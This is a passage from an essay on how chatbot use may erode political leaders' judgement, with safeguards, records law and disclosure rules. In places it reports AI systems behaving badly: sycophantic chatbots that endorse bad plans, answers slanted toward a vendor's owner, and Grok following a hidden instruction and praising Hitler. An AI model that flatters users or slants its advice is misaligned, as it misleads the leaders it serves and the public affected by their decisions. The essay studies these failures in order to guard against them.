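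Decisions are hard to grade when there is no agreed right answer, but researchers can still assess how well a leader explains and defends them. Two ministers may disagree about a carbon tax while both understand who would pay it and what would change their own minds. A third may repeat one of those positions from a briefing but be unable to answer a follow-up question. If AI makes ministers more like the third, their independent judgement has suffered even if the policy is sound.

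Today's presidents and prime ministers mostly learned their skills before chatbots existed, so for them the danger is losing those skills or not using them. The evidence is stronger for people who are still learning, so aides and first-time candidates are a greater concern. An aide who is 25 now may be a minister at 45. If she has never had to turn 40 pages of conflicting evidence into one recommendation, she may reach office without an ability that earlier ministers routinely acquired. Nobody has followed politicians for long enough to know whether this will happen.

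Some loss of skill may be worth accepting. Suppose a leader is right on 85% of decisions with AI and 70% without it, and that after years of use she is right on only 60% without it. If AI is available for 95% of her decisions, she will be right on 83.75% overall, compared with 70% if she had never used it. The trade would be bad only if decisions made without AI mattered, on average, more than 28.5 times as much as the others. Some might matter that much, because a leader may have to do without AI when a matter is too secret to type into a chatbot or when an attack has cut off her communications.

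This calculation leaves out the decisions she makes with AI where she has to notice its mistakes. If she loses the skill she needs to check the AI's advice, her 85% will fall too, unless the AI improves. The programmers' results are worrying because the gap was largest in finding errors.

### Using AI as a tutor

AI could also improve a leader's judgement by giving her more practice. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), a survey of 331 software developers at Microsoft, 36.9% described work that AI had made possible for them for the first time. They also described learning new skills with it. These are self-reports from people whose employer sells AI, and the Turkish students' results show that solving more problems with AI needn't mean learning more. But the developers had also written down standards and background knowledge they had previously kept in their heads, so that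 the AI could follow them. A minister might similarly discover that she had never decided what makes a housing policy good if she had to write it down for a chatbot to apply.

How a minister uses a chatbot could affect how much she learns from it. If she wants to learn about water pricing, she can ask for a recommendation, or she can write her own and have the chatbot question it. She can also ask for past cases with the outcomes hidden, predict each outcome, and check her prediction against a source. In an hour she could work through ten reforms, more than most ministers see in a career. This partly overcomes the problem of slow feedback, if the cases are real and the chatbot hasn't chosen them to suit her opinion.

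Rehearsal is another promising use. A leader can practise as often as she likes with a chatbot playing a hostile interviewer or a foreign negotiator, and a bad answer has no consequences. She would have to watch what behaviour the rehearsal rewards, because a president who practised crises in a game like Payne's might learn that whoever escalates further usually wins.

There is still little evidence that AI tutoring builds judgement. Students who used the hint-giving chatbot avoided the harm that ordinary ChatGPT did, but they learned no more than students who practised alone. The programmers who asked the AI about concepts scored about as well as those who worked without it. Both results suggest that careful users can avoid most of the harm. An AI tutor might help more when the alternative is no practice at all, as is often the case for politicians.

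### Following officials for several years

To learn what years of AI use do to political judgement, researchers would have to test the same people repeatedly without AI.

Researchers could recruit legislative aides, some new and some with at least ten years' experience, and test them before assigning them at random to one of three groups. One group would use an ordinary chatbot to analyse bills. Another would use a chatbot that asks for the aide's own analysis before giving its view. The third would analyse bills without AI but could use it for other work, since few offices would accept a complete ban lasting years.

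Every six months, all the aides would spend a morning in a supervised room without AI. They would forecast upcoming votes, look for mistakes planted in a briefing and defend a recommendation against hostile questions. Graders from several parties, who didn't know which group an aide was in, would score how well she explained her position and responded to objections, whatever the position was. At randomly chosen sessions, the researchers would pay aides for good performance. If scores recovered as soon as money was at stake, the aides would have kept the skill but stopped using it.

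After four years, everyone would analyse bills without AI for three months and then retake the tests, to show whether any decline disappears, as Pedersen and colleagues suspect it does among doctors. If the experienced aides who used AI declined compared with those who worked without it, that would indicate lost skill. If the new aides with AI improved more slowly than those without it, they would have failed to learn some of the skill.

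To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two groups, researchers would normally need about 175 people in each. Testing everyone at the start as well would reduce that to about 110 if early and late scores had a correlation of 0.6. But some aides would leave during the study because they changed jobs or their bosses lost elections. If a quarter left, each group would have to start with about 150.

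Cheating would further raise the number of participants needed. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 25% to 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, even after explicit warnings. If 30% of the aides in the group without AI did the same, the difference between the groups would shrink, and each group would need about 300 people. Most legislatures could not fill three groups of that size alone, but several American states could run the study together. Their legislators could take the same tests, but they would be harder to recruit, and researchers could not tell them which chatbot to use.

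## Which safeguards keep the judgement with the leader

A leader who uses a chatbot now needs safeguards before a four-year study of legislative aides could be finished. She can change her own habits, her office can impose duties on her, and companies can change the systems they sell. These measures address different failures. For example, writing down her own view before she asks the chatbot may keep her from accepting its first answer, but it won't reveal that a vendor has slanted that answer.

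### Thinking before asking

The simplest habit is for the leader to write down her first judgement before opening the chatbot, with a reason and a rough level of confidence. She may then accept the chatbot's answer less readily, and she can check later how far her view shifted towards it.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested ways to make people think before accepting an AI's advice. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient three times out of four. In some designs, its suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. In the "cognitive forcing" designs, people had to answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw them.

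| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing helped people catch more of the AI's mistakes, though on those questions they still did much worse than people without AI. It made no significant difference to the overall score, probably because people also rejected some good suggestions. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the averages imply that when it was right, people found the ingredient about 72% of the time with immediate suggestions and 67% with cognitive forcing. At those rates, cognitive forcing would raise accuracy only if the AI was wrong on more than about 21% of questions.

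A leader with a very accurate system might therefore make slightly more mistakes by thinking first. She would still have a reason to do it, because she would be more likely to understand why she agreed with the answer.

The three forcing designs did about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that writing an answer first is better than waiting. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that protected them most. People who enjoy hard thinking benefited more than others. Buçinca and colleagues used decisions about meals because experts such as judges and doctors are difficult and expensive to recruit.

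In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested how 308 people relied on answers from language models. Explanations made people rely more on the answers, including the wrong ones. People relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources or the explanations contradicted themselves. A leader could therefore ask for sources as well as arguments, though she or an aide would have to open those sources.

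Writing down a first judgement takes a few minutes, but it can make a confident leader more stubborn, because she now has a position to defend. It may help if she also writes down what would change her mind.

### Asking both ways

A leader can also ask an AI the question twice, once as a supporter of her plan and once as an opponent, in separate conversations without her name or chat history. This checks for sycophancy and for the effect of her wording. The South Korean politicians who questioned Gemini did this unintentionally, since each side asked its own version of the question.

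Take the sycophantic adviser that endorses 90% of good plans and 80% of bad ones. Suppose it flatters opponents to the same degree, endorsing the rejection of 90% of bad plans and 80% of good ones, and that its two answers are otherwise independent. For a plan that is equally likely to be good or bad, the results are:

| The adviser's two answers | How often | What she learns |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with her both times | 72% | Nothing about the plan |
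| Takes the same side both times | 26% | That side is right 69% of the time |
| Disagrees with her both times | 2% | Nothing about the plan |

A leader can ask the AI about a plan twice, once as a supporter and once as an opponent. This usually tells her nothing about the plan, but it shows her that the answer is uninformative, which is useful if she was about to quote it. It takes a second conversation, and it doesn't reveal a bias that stays the same whoever asks, such as one that favours the system's owner.

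Asking for the strongest opposing case is meant to find objections that a leader's staff are too timid to raise. The evidence is mixed. Disagreeable chatbots moderated people's views in experiments by Rathje and colleagues, but Nemeth and colleagues found role-played dissent less useful than real dissent. A chatbot can also write a good case against almost any plan, so the leader should treat that case as a list of claims to check, not as a reason in itself to abandon the plan.

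A human adviser should then reply to the chatbot's answer in writing. This is the best protection against gaps in the chatbot's knowledge, because the adviser may know about a promise or a quarrel that nobody typed in. It works only if the adviser hasn't asked the same chatbot. A candidate without staff could ask a friend or a colleague from another district, though that person may be less willing to read a long policy document.

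### One decision, from question to record

Suppose a prime minister has to decide by Friday whether to extend a temporary cut in fuel tax. Before asking anyone, she writes that she would extend it for all drivers. She expects ending it to add 0.4 percentage points to inflation, and notes that she would let the cut end if the figure were below 0.2.

An aide then puts the question to a chatbot in three new conversations. The chatbot estimates the effect on inflation at 0.5 points when asked for reasons to extend the cut, 0.1 points when asked for reasons to end it, and 0.2 points when asked neutrally. Because the estimates depend heavily on the wording, the aide asks for the source of each and gives the prime minister all three.

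The aide also asks the chatbot for the strongest case against the leader's plan. The reply is that much of the money goes to well-off households with several cars, and that a cut for hauliers alone would protect food prices more cheaply. The leader hadn't considered that option. She writes a second judgement before any official has commented.

Before she decides, a finance ministry official who hasn't used the chatbot reads the exchange. He finds that the estimate of 0.1 came from a country where hauliers can reclaim fuel tax, so it doesn't apply. He confirms the point about well-off households and adds that the hauliers' contracts come up for renewal in three months.

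| When she wrote it | Who gets the tax cut | Expected effect of ending it |
|---|---|---|
| Before asking | All drivers | 0.4 points |
| After the chatbot | Hauliers | 0.25 points |
| After the official | Hauliers, for three months | 0.3 points |

The second row shows the chatbot's influence. Her estimate moved from 0.4 to 0.25 when the neutral answer was 0.2, which is a high weight of advice (0.75). The chatbot also supplied the option she chose. Without that row, she would seem to have moved only halfway towards the chatbot's estimate, and nobody could tell whether the idea of helping only hauliers came from the chatbot or the official.

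The record can't show what she would have thought of by herself with another hour, or whether the question was the right one, since no step involved considering whether the money would do more good on the railways. But if she keeps forty such records, her office can count how often a chatbot changed her mind and, where the outcome is known, how often the change helped. No published study seems to have tested the whole procedure.

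### What American law says about a president's prompts

A private record helps the leader, but others can challenge her only if there is a duty to keep the record and eventually show it to someone. For US presidents, that duty comes mainly from the Presidential Records Act of 1978, which Congress passed after Richard Nixon tried to keep control of his White House tapes.

The Presidential Records Act gives the government ownership of the records that presidents and their staff create or receive in their official work, but not purely private ones. Presidents must also make sure that their "activities, deliberations, decisions, and policies" are adequately documented, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Authority to Regulate Presidential Recordkeeping* (2026). If a president asks a chatbot about a military operation, both the question and the reply would seem to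 qualify as records. House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026) read the law this way in their letter about Grok, but no court appears to have ruled on chatbots.

The session with Musk is a hard case for the definition because when a president talks to a chatbot on a visitor's phone, the only written copy may belong to the visitor or the company. The president's duty to document his deliberations might still apply, but archivists would have no record to collect.

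Even a perfect record would not help voters for years. The president controls access while in office. The public can't see anything until five years after he leaves, he can hold back some categories for up to 12 years, and he or a later president can still claim privilege after that. One advantage of the delay is that a president can ask an embarrassing question without it soon appearing in the newspapers.

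The Act is now in dispute. On 1 April 2026 the Justice Department's *Constitutionality of the Presidential Records Act* (2026) concluded that it is unconstitutional, partly because it exceeds the powers of Congress. White House lawyers then told staff that they had to save work-related texts from personal devices only in limited cases, such as when a text was the sole record of an official action. On 20 May a federal judge ordered officials to follow the Act and preserve such messages, according to *Judge rules Trump White House must comply with Presidential Records Act* (2026) by CREW, a watchdog group that was a party to the case. On 16 October appeals judges pressed the government's lawyer to say where a president's power over his papers ends, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim*. The appeals court does not seem to have ruled yet.

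The order concerned text messages. If a White House applied the same guidance to chatbots, staff would decide which of their own questions were important enough to keep, and they would struggle to identify answers that had influenced them without their knowledge.

A separate law covers federal agencies, and their rules on AI are clearer. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, dated 21 August 2026, states that using an AI platform doesn't by itself create a federal record. Whether the material becomes a record depends on what the agency does with it, such as relying on it for a decision or circulating it. An answer that stays on ChatGPT's or Claude's servers doesn't necessarily count as something the agency has received.

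In one of the memo's scenarios, an employee asks an AI system questions to explore topics for a paper, then changes her focus and never uses or shares the answers. The questions and answers are probably not records. It makes sense not to archive every idle question, but the conversation may have been why she changed her focus, and without a record no one could find that out later.

The National Archives also lets agencies destroy an "intermediary" record, one used to create a later record, as soon as the later record exists. If a chatbot conversation counts as intermediary, an agency could keep the final memo and delete the prompts, which a historian would need to tell whether the official or the chatbot came up with the recommendation. The National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies* instead advises agencies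 to decide which prompts and outputs to keep based on risk. It warns that AI systems generally lack the functions good record-keeping needs, so leaving a conversation in the chatbot's history isn't a safe way to preserve it.

### The release of Peter Kyle's queries

Britain offers the best example of what disclosure can reveal. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, had said publicly that he used ChatGPT in his job. In January 2025 someone requested his full ChatGPT history, including any official use of a personal account. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *FOI2025-00038* (2025) records that the department refused the request on 11 February.

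The magazine New Scientist got further, although its first request failed because the history mixed personal and official conversations, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *FOI act could cover use of AI tools* (2025). Its reporter Chris Stokel-Walker then asked only for queries Kyle had entered "in an official capacity", and in March the magazine published what it received. Earlier attempts to get ministers' web searches had failed because a search doesn't produce new information, according to The New World's *Will this stop politicians from using AI?* A chatbot writes new text in reply, so Kyle's conversations were treated more like an exchange of emails.

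Kyle had asked why small and medium-sized British businesses were so slow to adopt AI. He had also asked which podcasts he should appear on and what "antimatter", "quantum" and "digital inclusion" meant. Two physicists told New Scientist that the answer on "quantum" was surprisingly good.

In *Tips on prompting ChatGPT for UK technology secretary Peter Kyle*, the programmer Willison (2025) thought Kyle's requests for definitions were a sensible use of ChatGPT but his question about businesses was a poor one. He expected the answer to be, at best, an average of what people had published before the model's training data ended, which for GPT-4o was September 2023. Kyle was also asking a company's product why more people aren't using products like it. In *What's been advising government on 'AI' policy?*, the London Freelance Branch of a journalists' union wondered whether Kyle should have declared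 a conflict of interest.

The released material shows that Kyle used ChatGPT but not whether or how much its answers influenced him, because it has no equivalent of the first and last rows in the prime minister's table. As Willison points out, Kyle may have glanced at the answers and then talked to experts, or he may have based policy on them.

The precedent has had limited effect, and the government later refused broader requests. The Scottish Government (2025) disclosed that, as of 11 April, it had given its officials and ministers no guidance on ChatGPT since the story appeared. Lawyers in Ireland have advised clients that the country's information law could also cover officials' chatbot use, but this advice is not a ruling.

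### Rules for parliaments and offices

Records laws written for governments often don't cover legislators. The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), an organisation of national parliaments, published *Guidelines for AI in parliaments* (2024) after its members adopted a resolution on AI and democracy in Geneva that October. The guidelines advise parliaments to adopt AI gradually and with careful planning, and come with examples of its use in drafting bills, producing transcripts and sorting large numbers of public submissions.

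In its checklist, the IPU advises parliaments to develop guidelines for keeping human oversight of AI-assisted lawmaking and to set rules for disclosing the use of AI in legislative work. It argues that politically sensitive work needs judgement that current AI systems can't replicate. That argument may weaken as the systems improve, but there would still be a case for human oversight because voters chose the legislators and can remove them.

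The guidelines aren't binding, and a parliament that adopts them still has to decide what counts as using AI. A rule that covers any help from AI would include spellcheckers, and members would soon attach the same notice to everything. A rule limited to speeches written entirely by AI would not cover a member who took all her arguments from a chatbot but wrote the sentences herself. The most informative rule would require members to say what the AI contributed, for example "options and figures, checked by staff", but it would also be the hardest to enforce. Without a rule, members seem unlikely to disclose anything, since Suvanto and colleagues found no case of disclosure.

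No parliament seems to have adopted a binding rule in 2026 requiring members to disclose AI advice on how to vote or what to propose. New rules that year mostly concerned agencies. One of them, the generative AI policy of the Department of the Interior (2026), which manages America's public lands, pushes staff towards taking more risk. It suggests exploring "reward mechanisms to incentivize responsible risk acceptance". Its best practices include documenting which risks staff accept, but an employee who expects a reward for speed has less reason to stop and think.

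Lists of approved tools mainly guard against leaks and against vendors reading a leader's questions. They can also make audits easier, because an office with one approved chatbot has only one to examine. But everyone then gets advice from the same chatbot, with the same blind spots. A minister may also turn to the chatbot on her phone if the approved one is much worse.

### Changing the system

A company could make its chatbot less sycophantic. This would protect even leaders who never adopt good habits, without taking any of their time. But the chatbot could adopt a plainer tone and still present one-sided facts. To address this, a leader's office could have the system draw past cases at random from a complete list, like the random examples in the number-puzzle experiment, so that it can't choose the ones that suit the leader. A company that makes such changes might lose some customers who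 prefer agreement.

When AI answers sound more reliable than they are, it would help if the AI said how uncertain it was. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from an AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less and got more questions right, though they still followed some wrong answers. The benefit depends on the AI expressing doubt about the answers that are actually unreliable. In AlgorithmWatch's test, two politicians' offices received opposite advice, and neither could tell this from the label "medium confidence".

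Publishing a chatbot's standing instructions lets outsiders check them for hidden orders, such as one Grok was once given to ignore certain sources. xAI began publishing Grok's instructions in May 2025, after the chatbot had brought up "white genocide" unprompted. In July, the published instructions included a new line telling Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. The line was public when Grok praised Hitler, so publication helped to explain the failure but didn't prevent it. Published instructions also don't show what data a model was trained on or how it was fine-tuned, and readers have to trust that the company is actually using them.

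Independent audits can test AI models' answers. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) had more than 10,000 Americans rate the answers that 24 models gave to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats thought nearly all the models leaned left. Asking the models to be neutral made their answers seem less slanted. These ratings don't measure accuracy, since an answer can seem slanted because the facts favour one side.

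Companies also audit themselves. In November 2025 Anthropic published a test that gives a model paired requests from opposite political sides and compares how well it helps with each. This applies the idea of asking both ways on a larger scale. Anthropic's Claude models scored well, as did Google's and xAI's, but Claude also did the grading, so outsiders have good reason to repeat the test.

A government that judges whether a model is neutral has an interest in the result too. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. An opposition leader might reasonably doubt that his administration would define "neutral" as she does. Auditors who report to several parties would be more credible, but they would need a budget, access to the models and permission to repeat the audit after every update.

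### Why leaders may not use the safeguards

Disclosure could lead politicians to hide their AI use. Schilke and Reimann found that people who disclose using AI are trusted less, which gives a politician a motive to move her questions to a private account. She may also ask fewer frank questions. Kyle's request for a definition of "quantum" was among the most useful he could have made, because a technology secretary who doesn't know the word should learn it. If ministers expect such questions to appear in the press, some will choose not to ask them.

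Delaying disclosure would reduce both problems. An office could seal its logs for several years and meanwhile let an independent officer inspect a random sample for signs of over-reliance, publishing only totals. Nobody would learn that a particular minister had asked a basic question. However, the sealed logs would be another collection of secrets that hackers could steal, and voters might learn about a serious failure only after the election it should have influenced.

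Time pressure is harder to solve. A leader who makes dozens of decisions a day can't spend 40 minutes on each, and officials reportedly ignored warnings before the Minab strike for the sake of speed. The full procedure makes sense for perhaps two or three decisions a week. She should settle in advance which kinds qualify, such as those that are hard to reverse or that affect the chatbot's owner, because in a crisis she will be tempted to skip any extra step. For the rest, she can write a single sentence before asking the chatbot, which takes less than a minute.

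It also helps if the leader can't skip the step of forming her own view first. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, this step wasn't optional because the screen withheld the AI's suggestion. A habit that depends on willpower may work less well. An aide could hold back the chatbot's answer until the leader has sent her own view, but the aide would have to be willing to refuse a prime minister who asked for it sooner.

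Nearly all the experimental evidence for these safeguards comes from ordinary users. Researchers tested the forcing designs on online workers, and tested stated uncertainty, sources and chatbots that disagree on members of the public. Leaders might benefit less, since they are busier and more confident, or more, since they have staff who can enforce a procedure. Records laws and disclosure rules have applied to officials, but nobody seems to have measured whether they improve judgement.

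Asking a second chatbot can reveal one owner's slant, but it adds little protection against ordinary mistakes. By Spiro's figures, two models are equivalent to only about 1.1 independent advisers. This is probably the most tempting safeguard because it takes seconds, but a leader with ten minutes to spare would usually do better to phone someone who knows the subject and hasn't asked a chatbot about it.
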